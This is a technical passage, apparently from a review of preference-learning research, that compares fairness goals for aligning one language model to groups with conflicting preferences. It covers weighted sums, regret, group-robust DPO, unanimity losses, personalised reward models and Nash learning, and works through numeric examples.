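Developers could train a single model to maximize the average reward, maximize the reward of the worst-off group, or minimize the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is how much less reward it gets from a given policy than from the policy best for that group. The table applies these three goals to a population with two groups and three possible responses.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
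|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the larger group (70%) | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Reward for the smaller group (30%) | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Average reward | **7.0** | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| Reward for the worse-off group | 0 | **3** | 0 |
| Regret of the larger group | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Regret of the smaller group | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Larger of the two regrets | 4 | **3** | 10 |

The average, which is also used to define distortion, is highest for y₁. Standard training also favours y₁, because it wins about 68% of comparisons with y₂ and 71% with y₃. The other two goals favour y₂, a compromise under which the larger group loses 3 and the smaller group gains 3 relative to y₁.

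The worst-off goal and the regret goal can also favour different responses. Suppose one response gives the larger group 10 and the smaller group 0, and another gives them 1 and 0.1. The worst-off goal favours the second response because the smaller group gets 0.1 more, even though the larger group gets 9 less. The regret goal favours the first because the smaller group loses only 0.1 compared with the second.

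### The case for weighted sums

If we add 20 to each of the smaller group's rewards in the table, they become 20, 23 and 24. The group's choices stay the same, because the Bradley-Terry model depends only on differences between rewards. The average still favours y₁, and the regrets don't change, so the regret goal still favours y₂. But the larger group now has the lower reward under every response, so the worst-off goal switches to y₁, which gives that group its highest reward, 10.

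No number of comparisons could show which version of the rewards is correct, so the worst-off goal depends on information the data can't provide. So does Nash social welfare, which multiplies the groups' rewards together. Under this rule, the three responses score 0, 21 and 0 with the original rewards, and 200, 161 and 0 after the addition, so the top-scoring response changes from the second to the first.

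Shirali and colleagues turn this into a general argument. They consider any rule that takes the groups' rewards for one response and returns a single score. Since anyone can add a constant to a group's rewards without changing its choices, they require the rule to rank responses in the same order whatever constants the groups have. Whether a change is an improvement can then depend only on how much each group gains or loses, and not on how well off the groups were to begin with. If such a rule is also continuous and the rewards can take any value in a range, it must rank responses by a weighted sum of the groups' rewards. Shirali and colleagues call these rules affine, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. (Their statement is slightly too strong, because the exponential of a weighted sum passes the same test, but it puts responses in the same order as the sum.)

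Intuitively, applying a rule that gives priority to the worse-off groups requires knowing which groups those are. Choices between responses reveal what each group would gain from a change, but not how well off the group already is.

The argument does not determine the weights. Shirali and colleagues prefer to weight everyone equally because they think anything else needs a strong justification. This is a moral position, and they acknowledge that the choice is a social and policy question and that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. In the table, y₂ has the highest weighted sum if the smaller group's total weight is between one half and seven eighths. A developer can therefore reach the compromise with a weighted sum if they count each member of the smaller group at least 2.33 times as much as each member of the larger one. The developer has to defend that number openly,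 whereas with the worst-off goal a similar judgement is hidden in the zero point of each group's rewards.

### Does the argument rule out regret?

Adding 20 to a group's rewards does not change its regret, because regret compares the group's reward with the best reward the same group could have had, and the constant cancels. The largest regret is not a weighted sum, but the proof does not apply to it. The proof covers only rules that score a response from the rewards for that response alone, while regret also uses the reward for the group's favourite response.

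Shirali and colleagues point out that Borda count escapes in the same way, and that its dependence on other responses causes its faults. Regret has a related fault. If a fourth response that gives the larger group 14 and the smaller group −10 is added to the table, the larger group's regrets for y₁ and y₂ rise from 0 and 3 to 4 and 7. The goal now favours y₁, although nobody would choose the new response for everyone. The average still favours y₁. Regret is less fragile than Borda count in one respect, because it depends on which responses are possible and not on how often each appears in the dataset.

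Regret also has the same limitation as Oko and colleagues' guarantee, because the best policy for each group must stay close to the reference policy. If the reference policy almost never produces the answers some users prefer, those users will appear to lose little under a shared policy, so a developer who minimises regret will have little reason to help them.

### Comparing rewards between people

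All three goals compare the size of one group's rewards with another's, but reward gaps also reflect how consistently people choose. If the smaller group read the responses more carefully, its reward gaps would grow even if its members cared no more about the outcome. The next table shows which response each goal favours when the smaller group's rewards change in this way, and when the developer rescales both groups' rewards to run from 0 to 1.

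| Goal | Original | Smaller group's rewards halved | Smaller group's rewards tripled | Both groups rescaled to 0–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | y₁ | y₁ | y₂ | y₂ |
| Highest reward for the worst-off group | y₂ | y₂ | y₂ | y₂ |
| Smallest worst-case regret | y₂ | y₁ | y₂ | y₂ |

The choice changes under both the average and the regret goal. The argument for weighted sums doesn't help here, since tripling a group's rewards has the same effect on the average as tripling its weight.

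Rescaling every group to the same range assumes that each group has the same amount at stake. A group that barely minds which answer it gets would count as much as one that finds an answer deeply offensive. The result also depends on which responses the developer includes, because the best and worst of them set the range.

Another option is to abandon rewards. Shirali and colleagues suggest that people may sometimes have no reward function at all, in which case a developer would have to state the objective in terms of choice probabilities. Nash learning already works from win rates, but this ignores how strongly people hold their preferences and lets the majority decide. In the table, y₁ beats both alternatives by majority vote, and would do so however strongly the smaller group objected.

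### Group robust preference optimisation

MixDPO widened preference margins for PRISM's subgroups without pursuing any fairness goal. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, build the goal into the loss. Their method, group robust preference optimisation, requires a dataset that records each annotator's group. It trains a policy to minimise the DPO loss of whichever group has the highest loss:

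minimise over policies: the largest of L₁, L₂, …, L_K

L_g is the average DPO loss on group g's comparisons. Equivalently, training is a game in which the policy lowers a weighted sum of the group losses while an opponent chooses the weights, which must add up to one, to make that sum as large as possible. The opponent therefore shifts weight towards the groups with the highest losses.

At each step, the algorithm draws a comparison, multiplies the weight of that comparison's group by the exponential of the loss times a step size, and rescales the weights to add up to one. It then updates the policy in proportion to the new weight. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.9 and 0.5. With a step size of 0.5, the first group's weight would rise to about 55% after one typical step and 88% after ten if the losses stayed the same. As training lowers the first group's loss,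 the weights shift more slowly.

The algorithm also corrects for group size. It samples a group that supplies a tenth of the data a tenth of the time, but multiplies the weight of each of that group's comparisons by ten. If training changes only the model's final layer and some further conditions hold, the gap between the worst-case loss and its best possible value shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps.

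The prompt identifies which group the model is answering. Ramesh and colleagues show that the policy that serves each group best separately also solves the robust problem, so a sufficiently flexible model can serve every group without trade-offs. Groups compete only because they share a network and data are limited. The method would help both Ann and Ben with the necklace question if the prompt identified who was asking, but it can't find a single answer that is fair to both.

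A group's loss can also be high because its members disagree with each other, even if the policy serves the group well. If a group's members split evenly on every pair, its loss can't fall below 0.69. If another group's members agree 90% of the time, its loss can fall to 0.33. A policy with no information about either group has a loss of 0.69 for both. That is already the lowest the worst loss can be, so the policy can minimize the worst loss without learning the second group's preferences. Subtracting the lowest loss each group could reach would remove this problem, just as regret removes the effect of adding a constant to a group's rewards.

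### Results for group robust training

Ramesh and colleagues first tested their robust method on synthetic data with two groups and 300 comparisons. They compared it with ordinary training and with a simpler correction that weights comparisons by the inverse of group size. When the groups differed only in size, the simpler correction did nearly as well as the robust method. The robust method had clearly lower worst-case losses when one group's preferences were harder to learn than the other's. But in one set-up, the version based on identity preference optimisation lowered the worst-case loss while choosing responses with worse true rewards than ordinary training did. The researchers say the method offers little advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and their preferences are equally hard to learn.

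They then trained Gemma-2B, a small open model, on GlobalOpinionQA questions from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They used identity preference optimisation, which pushes the gap between the two responses' log probability ratios towards a fixed target. Averaged over five runs, the robust version had a lower loss and higher accuracy for the worst-served country, and a smaller gap between the best- and worst-served countries.

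The paper shows results by country only in charts, which number the countries without naming them. Groups 2 and 5 lagged at the start, and the algorithm gave them more weight and the other three less. If the numbers follow the order in which the paper lists the countries, these groups were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most examples (712) and China the fewest (309), so a shortage of data would not explain which groups lagged. The model already ranked these two groups' answers less accurately before preference training began.

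The test set was one tenth of the data, which leaves only about 31 examples for China, so a single answer changes that country's accuracy by about three percentage points. The researchers also treated each country's most common answer as preferred and a random other answer as rejected. The model therefore learned each country's most common view, and people who held other views had no influence on the model.

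### Min-max regret aggregation

Chidambaram and colleagues address the case where the model doesn't know who is asking. They start from the policies that EM-DPO learns for each hidden type and combine them into one policy with the smallest worst-case regret. For type k, with its own policy π_k, the regret of a shared policy π is

R_k(π) = average of r_k over responses from π_k − average of r_k over responses from π

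where r_k is the implicit reward of π_k. It can stand in for the type's true reward because the difference between them cancels when both averages use the same prompts. The method can therefore measure regret without a separate reward model, provided that EM-DPO has found the right types and policies.

Minimising this regret directly is expensive, because every training step has to generate new responses and score them with all the type policies. The researchers tested a lighter version:

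1. Give all types equal weight.
2. Weight each annotator's comparisons by the average weight of the types the annotator might belong to. If an annotator belongs to two types with probabilities 0.85 and 0.15, and the types have weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the comparisons get a weight of 0.43.
3. Train the shared policy with DPO on the weighted comparisons for 250 batches.
4. Measure each type's regret and increase the weights of the types with high regret.
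5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for 20 rounds in all.

Every annotator counts equally in the first round, so the method starts as ordinary DPO, and it stays fairly close to DPO afterwards. At the published rate, if one type's regret stayed 4 above another's throughout, its annotators would end up counting 2.2 times as much as the other type's.

Another version trains no new policy and instead answers each prompt with one of the type policies, picked at random with fixed probabilities. It finds those probabilities by solving a small game. This takes little compute but can't produce compromises. In the table of rewards, if one type policy always gives y₁ and the other always gives y₃, the best mixture gives y₁ about 71% of the time and never gives y₂.

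### Results for min-max regret

The researchers compared the lighter version with plain DPO and with picking one of the type policies at random. The table shows the regret for each of the four types that EM-DPO found.

| Data | Method | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Type 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA | Min-max regret | 0 | 0 | 1.73 | 0 |
| | Plain DPO | 0.78 | 0 | 3.18 | 0 |
| | Random type policy | 2.84 | 2.61 | 3.54 | 0 |
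| Synthetic personalities | Min-max regret | 0 | 3.44 | 0 | 1.74 |
| | Plain DPO | 0 | 4.14 | 0 | 1.46 |
| | Random type policy | 5.98 | 6.26 | 4.44 | 4.80 |

A zero means that the shared policy earned at least as much reward as the type's own policy. This can happen because the type's own policy is penalized for departing from the reference policy, so it isn't optimized for reward alone.

Compared with plain DPO, the method cut the worst regret by 46% on the opinion polls and by 17% on the personalities, though the regret of the second-worst personality type rose slightly, from 1.46 to 1.74. Picking a type policy at random did worst on both datasets, so training several policies doesn't by itself make a service fair.

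The regrets are calculated for inferred types of simulated people, and EM-DPO recovered the types in the personality data poorly. Regret is also measured using the same policies it is meant to evaluate. Chidambaram and colleagues identify type 3 in the polls as Mexico, yet plain DPO predicted Mexican respondents' choices slightly better than EM-DPO did. A policy can therefore have a large regret in implicit reward and still predict people's preferences accurately.

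Fairness also added computing time beyond training the type policies. Generating and scoring the initial responses took about an hour, and each round took another 15 minutes, so 20 rounds would take about six hours in total.

### When one group's gain is another's loss

Even with different weights, a training step can help one group while hurting another. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes RACO, which adjusts the direction of each step. RACO's objectives are criteria such as helpfulness and harmlessness, each with its own preference labels and DPO loss. The same mathematics would apply to groups if the dataset recorded them.

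The gradient of a loss is the direction in which it rises fastest, so training moves the opposite way. In a toy model with two parameters, suppose the gradients for two objectives are (4, 1) and (−1, 1). With equal weights, they combine to (1.5, 1). A small step against this combined gradient lowers the first loss but raises the second, because −1 × 1.5 + 1 × 1 is negative. RACO adds a correction that favours whichever objective is doing worst. With a correction strength of 0.4, the direction becomes about (0.99, 1.51), and a small step against that lowers both losses.

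The correction can favour an objective that the developer considers unimportant. RACO therefore caps each objective's weight in the correction at the weight the developer gave it. Suppose the developer's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, but the correction would use 0.1 and 0.9. RACO keeps the 0.1 and reduces the 0.9 to 0.2, so the second objective's share of the correction falls from 90% to two thirds. Chen and colleagues report better trade-offs than existing methods on summarisation and safety tasks with Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models.

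RACO makes it easier to reach a good compromise but doesn't determine which one. At any point its training converges to, no small change would lower every loss, and none would improve the developer's weighted sum. Plain weighted training aims for the same kind of point. In the table of rewards, all three responses are Pareto optimal, meaning that no alternative would help one group without hurting the other, so avoiding needless harm doesn't rule out any of them.

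### Choosing whose labels to collect

A developer can also act on fairness before training, when deciding whose judgements to pay for. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting where a language model predicts each person's choices from a profile and the developer can replace only some of the predictions with real labels. If the predictions are inaccurate for certain people, the trained model will represent those people poorly.

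They give each person a utility U, which is one minus the average squared error of the labels used for that person. A real label has zero error. The method then chooses labels to maximise

Σ w_i · (U_i + ε)^ρ / ρ

where w_i is person i's weight, ε is a small constant and ρ sets the priority for people with low utility. When ρ is 1, the formula is a weighted average. As ρ becomes very negative, it approaches the goal of helping the worst-off person. The main experiments set ρ to −5 and ε to 0.5, so the same improvement counts about four times as much for a person with a utility of 0.6 as for one with 0.9.

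The developer can't know a prediction's error before buying the label, so three larger language models estimate it. If the base model gives a 0.8 chance that someone prefers a response and the larger models also average 0.8, the expected squared error is 0.16. If the larger models average 0.3, the expected squared error is 0.46, and a real label is worth more. The method repeatedly picks the label with the largest estimated gain. Ding and colleagues prove that this is the best use of a fixed budget if the estimates are right.

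They also prove that maximising an unweighted average can leave one group below its minimum standard even when the budget is large enough for every group to meet its own. They show that if the standards are jointly achievable, some set of group weights leads to an allocation that meets them all, which supports the reply about weights.

In the experiments, the method chose 20% of the labels, giving double weight to a target group of one tenth of the people and priority to those with low utility. DPO then trained a four-billion-parameter model on these labels and on predictions for the rest. The resulting policies closed 75% to 86% of the gap in average predictive accuracy between training on predictions alone and training on true labels alone. Prioritising badly represented people was therefore compatible with a large average gain, probably because the worst predictions have the most room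 for improvement. However, the "human" labels in these training experiments were synthetic.

Utility defined by label accuracy has a natural zero and the same units for everyone, which avoids the difficulty of comparing rewards between people. But the purpose of accurate labels is to train a policy that serves people well, and that policy must still resolve conflicts between their preferences if it has no information about who is asking. Under this measure, indecisive people also appear poorly represented. For someone who chooses at random, a prediction of 50% is perfect but still has an expected squared error of 0.25, so the method may use its budget to collect random choices.

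### What the average user loses

A policy can randomise its answers, which changes what must be given up to meet each goal. This table shows the best policies for the two groups in the original example when randomising is allowed.

| Goal | Policy | Larger group's reward | Smaller group's reward | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | Always y₁ | 10 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Smallest worst-case regret | y₁ a third of the time, y₂ otherwise | 8 | 2 | 6.2 |
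| Highest reward for the worst-off group | y₂ and y₃ half the time each | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Minimising regret lowers the average user's reward by 0.8. Maximising the worst-off group's reward lowers it by 3.5, half of the original average. Compared with always giving y₂, the second approach lowers the larger group's reward by 3.5 and raises the smaller group's by only 0.5.

Under the regret goal, the average user loses at most the worst-case regret. For example, if no group falls more than 2 short of its best possible reward, the population can't fall more than 2 short on average. The worst-off goal doesn't guarantee such a limit.

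Applying a fairness rule to each response separately can make everyone worse off. Suppose a model can give two groups rewards of either 5 and 1 or 2 and 2 on one question, and either 1 and 5 or 2 and 2 on another. Choosing the response with the higher minimum reward each time gives each group a total of 4. Choosing the unequal response both times gives each group 6. Chidambaram and colleagues average regret over all prompts, so gains on one question can make up for losses on another.

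A similar effect may explain a result in *APPA* (2026), which studies federated training, where groups keep their own data and a server combines their feedback. *APPA* uses reinforcement learning rather than direct alignment. Training on the minimum of the groups' rewards made their scores more equal, but the worst-served group scored lower than it did under a rule that adapts the groups' weights during training. On one GlobalOpinionQA task, the worst-served group scored about 0.81 to 0.84 under the adaptive rule, compared with 0.66 to 0.72 for the untrained models. The untrained models already scored about 0.94 out of 1 for equality, because an equality index is high when groups are served equally, even if all are served badly.

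The evidence on averages is limited but not alarming. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) reports that adaptive weights brought the equality index to about 0.99 while average scores stayed competitive. In the tests of min-max regret, average regret across the four types fell from 0.99 to 0.43 on the polls and from 1.40 to 1.30 on the personalities. However, those regret averages count each type equally, so the average user could still be worse off if the types that did worse were large.

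Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that training for the worst case can harm average performance. They suggest minimising (1 − χ) times the average loss plus χ times the worst group's loss, where χ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. If regret replaces loss and the model doesn't randomise, y₂ in the table becomes a better choice than y₁ once χ exceeds about 0.55. Ramesh and colleagues leave the choice of χ to future work. Like the weights in a weighted sum, χ can't be chosen from data alone, because the data can show how much each value would disadvantage each group but not how much disadvantage is acceptable.

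## Whether a separate reward model can be avoided

Most methods for diverse preferences do without a separately trained reward model. Avoiding one is harder when a single policy must maximise the average reward of several types of people. A direct loss can learn that policy exactly, but only if it excludes every comparison on which the types disagree. Training a reward model for each type removes this restriction. Some methods assume no reward functions, but the main one still needs a separately trained model of people's choices.

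### Three senses of "without a reward model"

"Without a reward model" can mean that a method trains no separate scoring model, that it uses no reinforcement learning, or that it doesn't assume people's choices come from reward functions. DPO has the first two properties but not the third, because its derivation starts from Bradley-Terry rewards. The same is true of EM-DPO, MoPLEx and MixDPO.

A developer can also keep the reward model but drop reinforcement learning, by using the reward model to label pairs of responses and then running DPO on the labelled pairs. Nash learning, by contrast, uses reinforcement learning and assumes no reward function, but it normally still trains a separate model to predict which of two responses people prefer.

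| Method | Trains a separate model to judge responses | Uses reinforcement learning | Assumes reward functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DPO, EM-DPO, MoPLEx, MixDPO | No | No | Yes |
| Reward model used to label pairs for DPO | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nash learning | Usually, for pairs | Yes | No |
| Identity preference optimisation | No | No | No |

Identity preference optimisation avoids all three. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) describes it as optimising people's preferences directly against a fixed opponent. But it optimises the Borda count, so its ranking can still change with the mix of responses in the dataset.

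### Learning the average from unanimous choices

Anonymous comparisons can't reveal the average reward, so Shirali and colleagues ask whether a direct method could learn it from much richer data. Suppose that all types are equally common and that the developer collects one label from each type on every pair. Let Δ_u be the reward that type u gives y₂ minus the reward it gives y₁. Type u picks y₂ with probability σ(Δ_u) and y₁ with probability σ(−Δ_u), and the ratio of these two probabilities is exp(Δ_u). The types choose independently, so the ratios multiply:

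P(all pick y₂) / P(all pick y₁) = exp(Δ₁) × exp(Δ₂) × … = exp(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + …)

With n types, the sum is n times the average gap. When the types are unanimous, they therefore pick y₂ with probability σ(n × average gap). This leads to a simple change to DPO. If everyone picked the same response, the loss is

−log σ(n · h)

where h is the policy's implicit reward gap in favour of that response. If anyone disagreed, the loss is zero. Shirali and colleagues prove that this loss is consistent, meaning that with unlimited data it leads to the policy that maximises the average reward, minus the usual penalty for leaving the reference policy.

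If two types have gaps of 3 and −1, they both pick y₂ 25.6% of the time and both pick y₁ 3.5% of the time. The ratio of these percentages is exp(2), or about 7.4, and half its logarithm is 1, the true average gap. Ordinary DPO, which pools all the votes, would estimate a gap of 0.45. But the new loss discards the other 71% of pairs, on which the two types disagree.

The waste grows quickly with the number of types. If half the types have a gap of 2 and half have a gap of −2, two types agree 21% of the time, four all agree 2% of the time, and ten all agree about once in 39,000 comparisons.

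If the types differ in size, the developer can collect labels from each in proportion to its size. In the population where 10% of people find y₂ offensive, each pair would get nine labels from the majority and one from the minority. Unanimous choices would then favour y₁ by about 400 to 1, which matches its higher average reward, whereas the pooled votes favour y₂. But all ten people would agree only about once in 6,400 comparisons, so each usable comparison would require around 64,000 labels.

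### Why disagreements don't help

Shirali and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, any consistent loss must discard every pair on which the types disagree. Their theorem assumes Bradley-Terry choices, more than three equally common types and one label from each type. It also assumes that the loss depends on the prompt and responses only through the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy assign.

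A short calculation gives the same result for two types, a case that the theorem doesn't cover. Let a = exp(Δ_A) and b = exp(Δ_B). The four possible outcomes occur in these proportions:

- Both types pick y₂: ab
- Both types pick y₁: 1
- Only type A picks y₂: a
- Only type B picks y₂: b

Each outcome pushes the policy's reward gap up or down, and at the optimum the pushes must cancel. Now consider every population whose average gap is 1. In all of them ab equals exp(2), so the combined push from unanimous pairs is always the same. The policy must also settle on the same gap in all of them. If the two kinds of disagreement push with strengths p and q, then

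p · a + q · exp(2)/a

must stay constant as a varies. That is possible only if p and q are both zero. The same reasoning works for three types.

Disagreements between the types contain information about how their preferences differ. With gaps of 3 and −1, type A picks y₂ while type B picks y₁ about 70% of the time, and the reverse happens about 1% of the time, which shows that A likes y₂ better than B does. But a single policy has only one reward gap for each pair of responses, so it can't represent a separate gap for each type.

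The result concerns learning one policy exactly in one step. The correction to DPO that uses two labels from the same person learns from disagreements, but it is approximate and needs an extra model to predict how one person's choices are related.

### A test with Llama 3

Shirali and colleagues tested the unanimity loss by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on about 161,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic HH. They replaced the human labels with the choices of three simulated types of annotator, whose choices depended only on the combined length of prompt and response. One type preferred long texts, one short and one medium. The table shows the share of test pairs that the trained models ranked in the same order as the average reward, as a mean over five runs.

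| | Each label from one random type | Unanimous labels |
|---|---|---|
| DPO policy | 67.4% | 71.7% |
| Reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% |

Unanimous labels improved both kinds of model by 4.3 percentage points. The improvement for policies ranged from one point to almost nine across the five runs.

The simulation left out the method's main drawback, which is the extra labelling needed to reach agreement. For each pair, the researchers kept drawing new labels from all three types until the labels agreed, so they never had to discard a pair. With gaps of 3 and −1, this would take almost seven labels per pair on average. It would be harder with real annotators, because someone who answers the same question twice will probably repeat the first answer, so the developer would need to find new people of the same type each time.

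The difference between the rows is much larger than the difference between the columns. Reward models matched the average reward about 22 points more often than policies trained on the same kind of labels. This is some evidence that an implicit reward is less accurate than a trained reward model. The set-up may exaggerate the difference, though, because it used a uniform reference policy. The implicit reward therefore depended entirely on the probability the model assigned to a text, and a language model's probabilities already vary strongly with length.

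### Averaging reward models and relabelling

As an alternative, Shirali and colleagues suggest training a reward model for each type, averaging their scores, and using the average to relabel a preference dataset. The developer can then run DPO on the new labels, without any reinforcement learning.

In the example with two types, A picks y₂ 95% of the time and B picks it 27% of the time. A reward model trained on A's choices would learn a reward gap of 3, and one trained on B's would learn −1. The average gap is 1, which is correct, and the method uses every label. The types don't need to judge the same pairs, because each reward model learns only from its own type's choices. When relabelling, the developer should make y₂ the winner with probability σ(1), or 73%. If the response with the higher average reward always won, DPO would train the model as if everyone strongly preferred that response.

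Shirali and colleagues did not test this procedure on diverse preferences, although they cite other research in which relabelling followed by DPO worked well. The procedure requires the developer to know or infer people's types, and to train and store a reward model for each type. Any errors in the reward models carry over into the new labels.

The scoring models don't have to be reward models. A policy trained with DPO on one type's comparisons has an implicit reward that estimates that type's reward, and the min-max regret method already uses policies this way. A developer could average the implicit rewards of several such policies and use the average to relabel the data. The theorem rules out learning the average exactly with a single direct loss, but it doesn't rule out this two-step method, which needs no separate reward model. The method might not work well, however, because the policies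 were much less accurate than the reward models in the Llama test.

### What reward models offer

Several methods keep reward models because these models make diverse preferences easier to combine. MaxMin-RLHF fits a mixture of reward models, one for each hidden type of user, and trains a policy to maximise the reward of the worst-off type. MiCRo also fits a mixture of reward models and adjusts their weights to the context. PAL represents people and responses as points in the same space and assumes that people prefer responses closer to their own ideal point. To add a new user, PAL only has to estimate that user's ideal point.

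If each group has its own scores, a developer can change the groups' weights without estimating their preferences again. In *APPA*, each group scores the policy's responses with its own fixed preference predictor, and groups with low scores in recent rounds get more weight. This weighting raised the worst-served group's score by up to 28% compared with a plain average.

However, reward models don't make hidden types easier to find. In the tests by Li and colleagues, MaxMin-RLHF and MiCRo recovered types about as poorly as EM-DPO did. Reward models can also treat people unequally, even when they take the user's identity into account. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested personalised reward models, which receive information about the user as well as the prompt and response. These models were less accurate for users with uncommon preferences, because common preferences dominated the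 training data.

PAFO tries to correct this in three steps. It trains a reward model on everyone's data, then makes specialised versions for minority groups by training it further on each group's data. Finally, it trains a single model to reproduce the difference in reward between the two responses in each comparison, as scored by whichever version suits the user. The final model needs the user's identity and past choices, but not a group label.

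The table shows how often different reward models predicted users' choices on two datasets. In PersonalLLM, the minority is the 15% of users with the least common preferences. In DSP, it consists of three types of users, each making up 5% of the total.

| Reward model | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, same for everyone | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
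| Group Preference Optimization | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Extra weight on minority data | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

On DSP, the standard reward model predicted minority users' choices less accurately than chance, because it had learned the majority's preferences and the minority often wanted the opposite. PAFO's minority accuracy is 43 points higher, but P-RLHF, the personalised model it builds on, already achieves 38 of those points, so most of the gain comes from knowing who the user is. Simply giving minority data more weight comes within two points of PAFO's minority accuracy on both datasets, although it lowers majority accuracy on DSP by about two points.

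*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) builds fairness into the reward model's loss. One version of the method, FARO, penalises the model if the average probability it gives to the response people preferred differs between demographic groups. The researchers trained it on PRISM and used it to choose answers in BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. With the small model Gemma-2-2B, it reduced the bias score on ambiguous questions from 14.7 to 6.8, while accuracy on those questions fell by less than one point.

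Choi and colleagues also give a proof that a fairer reward model leads to a policy that is at least as fair, apart from a small error. Their main tests provide little evidence about this, because they use the reward model only to choose between existing answers or pick the best of ten generated ones. The fairness penalty does not require a separate reward model, because it applies to the predicted probability of each choice, which a DPO policy can also provide. The researchers describe how to extend the method to DPO.

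### Cost and stability

Not having to train a second network is the only saving of direct methods over standard RLHF that requires giving up the reward model. Relabelling followed by DPO keeps the reward model and still avoids reinforcement learning and its instability.

How much a developer gains by avoiding a reward model depends on how many policies they want. For a single shared policy, a developer could train a reward model for each type, relabel the data and then delete the reward models. Min-max regret requires training a policy for each type before training the shared one, so it avoids separate reward models but still involves training several large networks.

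Direct methods have a clearer advantage if each type of person gets their own policy. EM-DPO uses the same networks to infer people's types and to generate responses for them. A method with separate reward models would have to train those before training the policies. Sharing most of the parameters between networks reduces the computing resources either approach needs.

A reward model can also score new responses during training, which a comparison of training costs leaves out. A developer who uses DPO and wants that feedback must collect new comparisons or use a model as a judge.

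### Preferences that no single reward function can represent

All the methods with reward functions assume that each type, or the whole population, ranks responses consistently. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls this a decisive disadvantage of the usual models of choice, because real preferences can form cycles. Munos and colleagues show how a cycle can arise even if every individual is consistent. Suppose three equally large groups rank three responses as follows:

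| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
| Group 2 | y₂ | y₃ | y₁ |
| Group 3 | y₃ | y₁ | y₂ |

Two of the three groups prefer y₁ to y₂, two prefer y₂ to y₃, and two prefer y₃ to y₁. No single reward function can match these majorities, because it would have to give y₁ a higher reward than y₂, y₂ a higher reward than y₃, and y₃ a higher reward than y₁. If all pairs are equally common, the Bradley-Terry model gives the three responses equal rewards and predicts an even split on every pair, although the true split is two to one.

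No single reward function can represent the cycle across the whole population, but a mixture of three, one for each group, could represent it perfectly. Methods that assume no reward functions are therefore most useful when the developer can't identify the groups, or when individuals contradict themselves.

### How Nash learning works

In the example, the Nash policy gives each response a third of the time, and no other policy beats it. A policy that favoured y₁ would lose to one that always gave y₃.

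The usual version has two stages, like standard RLHF. First, the developer trains a preference model, which reads a prompt and two responses and predicts the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. The policy then generates a response, an opponent generates another, and the preference model's prediction is the reward for reinforcement learning. Munos and colleagues also describe a version with no preference model, but it needs people to judge new responses throughout training.

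A preference model avoids one of the main problems with Borda count because it estimates the win rate of each pair separately. With enough data on every pair, its predictions don't depend on how often each response appears. In the earlier example, a few more comparisons with y₃ made DPO switch from y₂ to y₁. Nash learning would always choose y₂, which narrowly beats both alternatives. In practice, the predictions will be worse for pairs unlike those in the training data.

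The policy can be its own opponent, an approach known as self-play. In self-play preference optimisation, the policy generates several responses, a preference model estimates how often each would beat the policy's other responses, and training makes the responses that win often more probable. The win rate determines the size of each change, so a developer can fit the new probabilities by regression instead of reinforcement learning. But the method still needs a preference model or another judge to compare the new responses.

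Self-play can cycle when preferences are cyclic. Suppose the policy gives y₁ 60% of the time and the other two responses 20% each. Against this policy, y₃ wins 57% of the time, so training makes y₃ more common. Once y₃ is common enough, y₂ starts to win, and then y₁ again. The average of the policies can approach the equilibrium while the latest policy keeps moving around it. To prevent this, Munos and colleagues developed Nash-MD, in which the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference policy. They prove that the latest policy then converges to the equilibrium of a game that includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, if the method can set the probability of each response separately.

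Munos and colleagues tried several versions of Nash learning on a summarisation task, with PaLM 2 Large as the judge. Self-play did about as well as standard RLHF, winning 49% of comparisons with it. A version of Nash-MD whose opponent was mostly the current policy won 60% of comparisons with standard RLHF and 59% with self-play. They caution that this is not a fair test of Nash learning against RLHF, because the two relied on different trained models, which may have differed in quality. The experiment also didn't involve groups with known conflicting preferences.

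### Whether Nash learning is fairer

Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash policy reflects diverse preferences better than the policy that maximises a learned reward. If Group 1 grows to 34% of the population and the other two groups shrink to 33% each, y₁ gets a slightly higher fitted reward than the other responses, so a policy that only maximises this reward would always give y₁. The Nash policy would give y₁ and y₃ 34% of the time each and y₂ 32% of the time, and these proportions would change only gradually if the groups changed size.

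The contrast is much weaker with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy. If β is 0.1 and the reference policy gives all three responses equally often, a policy trained the standard way would give y₁ 38% of the time, y₂ 33% and y₃ 29%. The fitted rewards are so close together that the penalty keeps the policy from giving one response almost every time.

The Nash policy is diverse only when no response beats all the others. When one does, the majority decides, as it would in the population with an offended minority, because without a reward function the method cannot represent how much people care.

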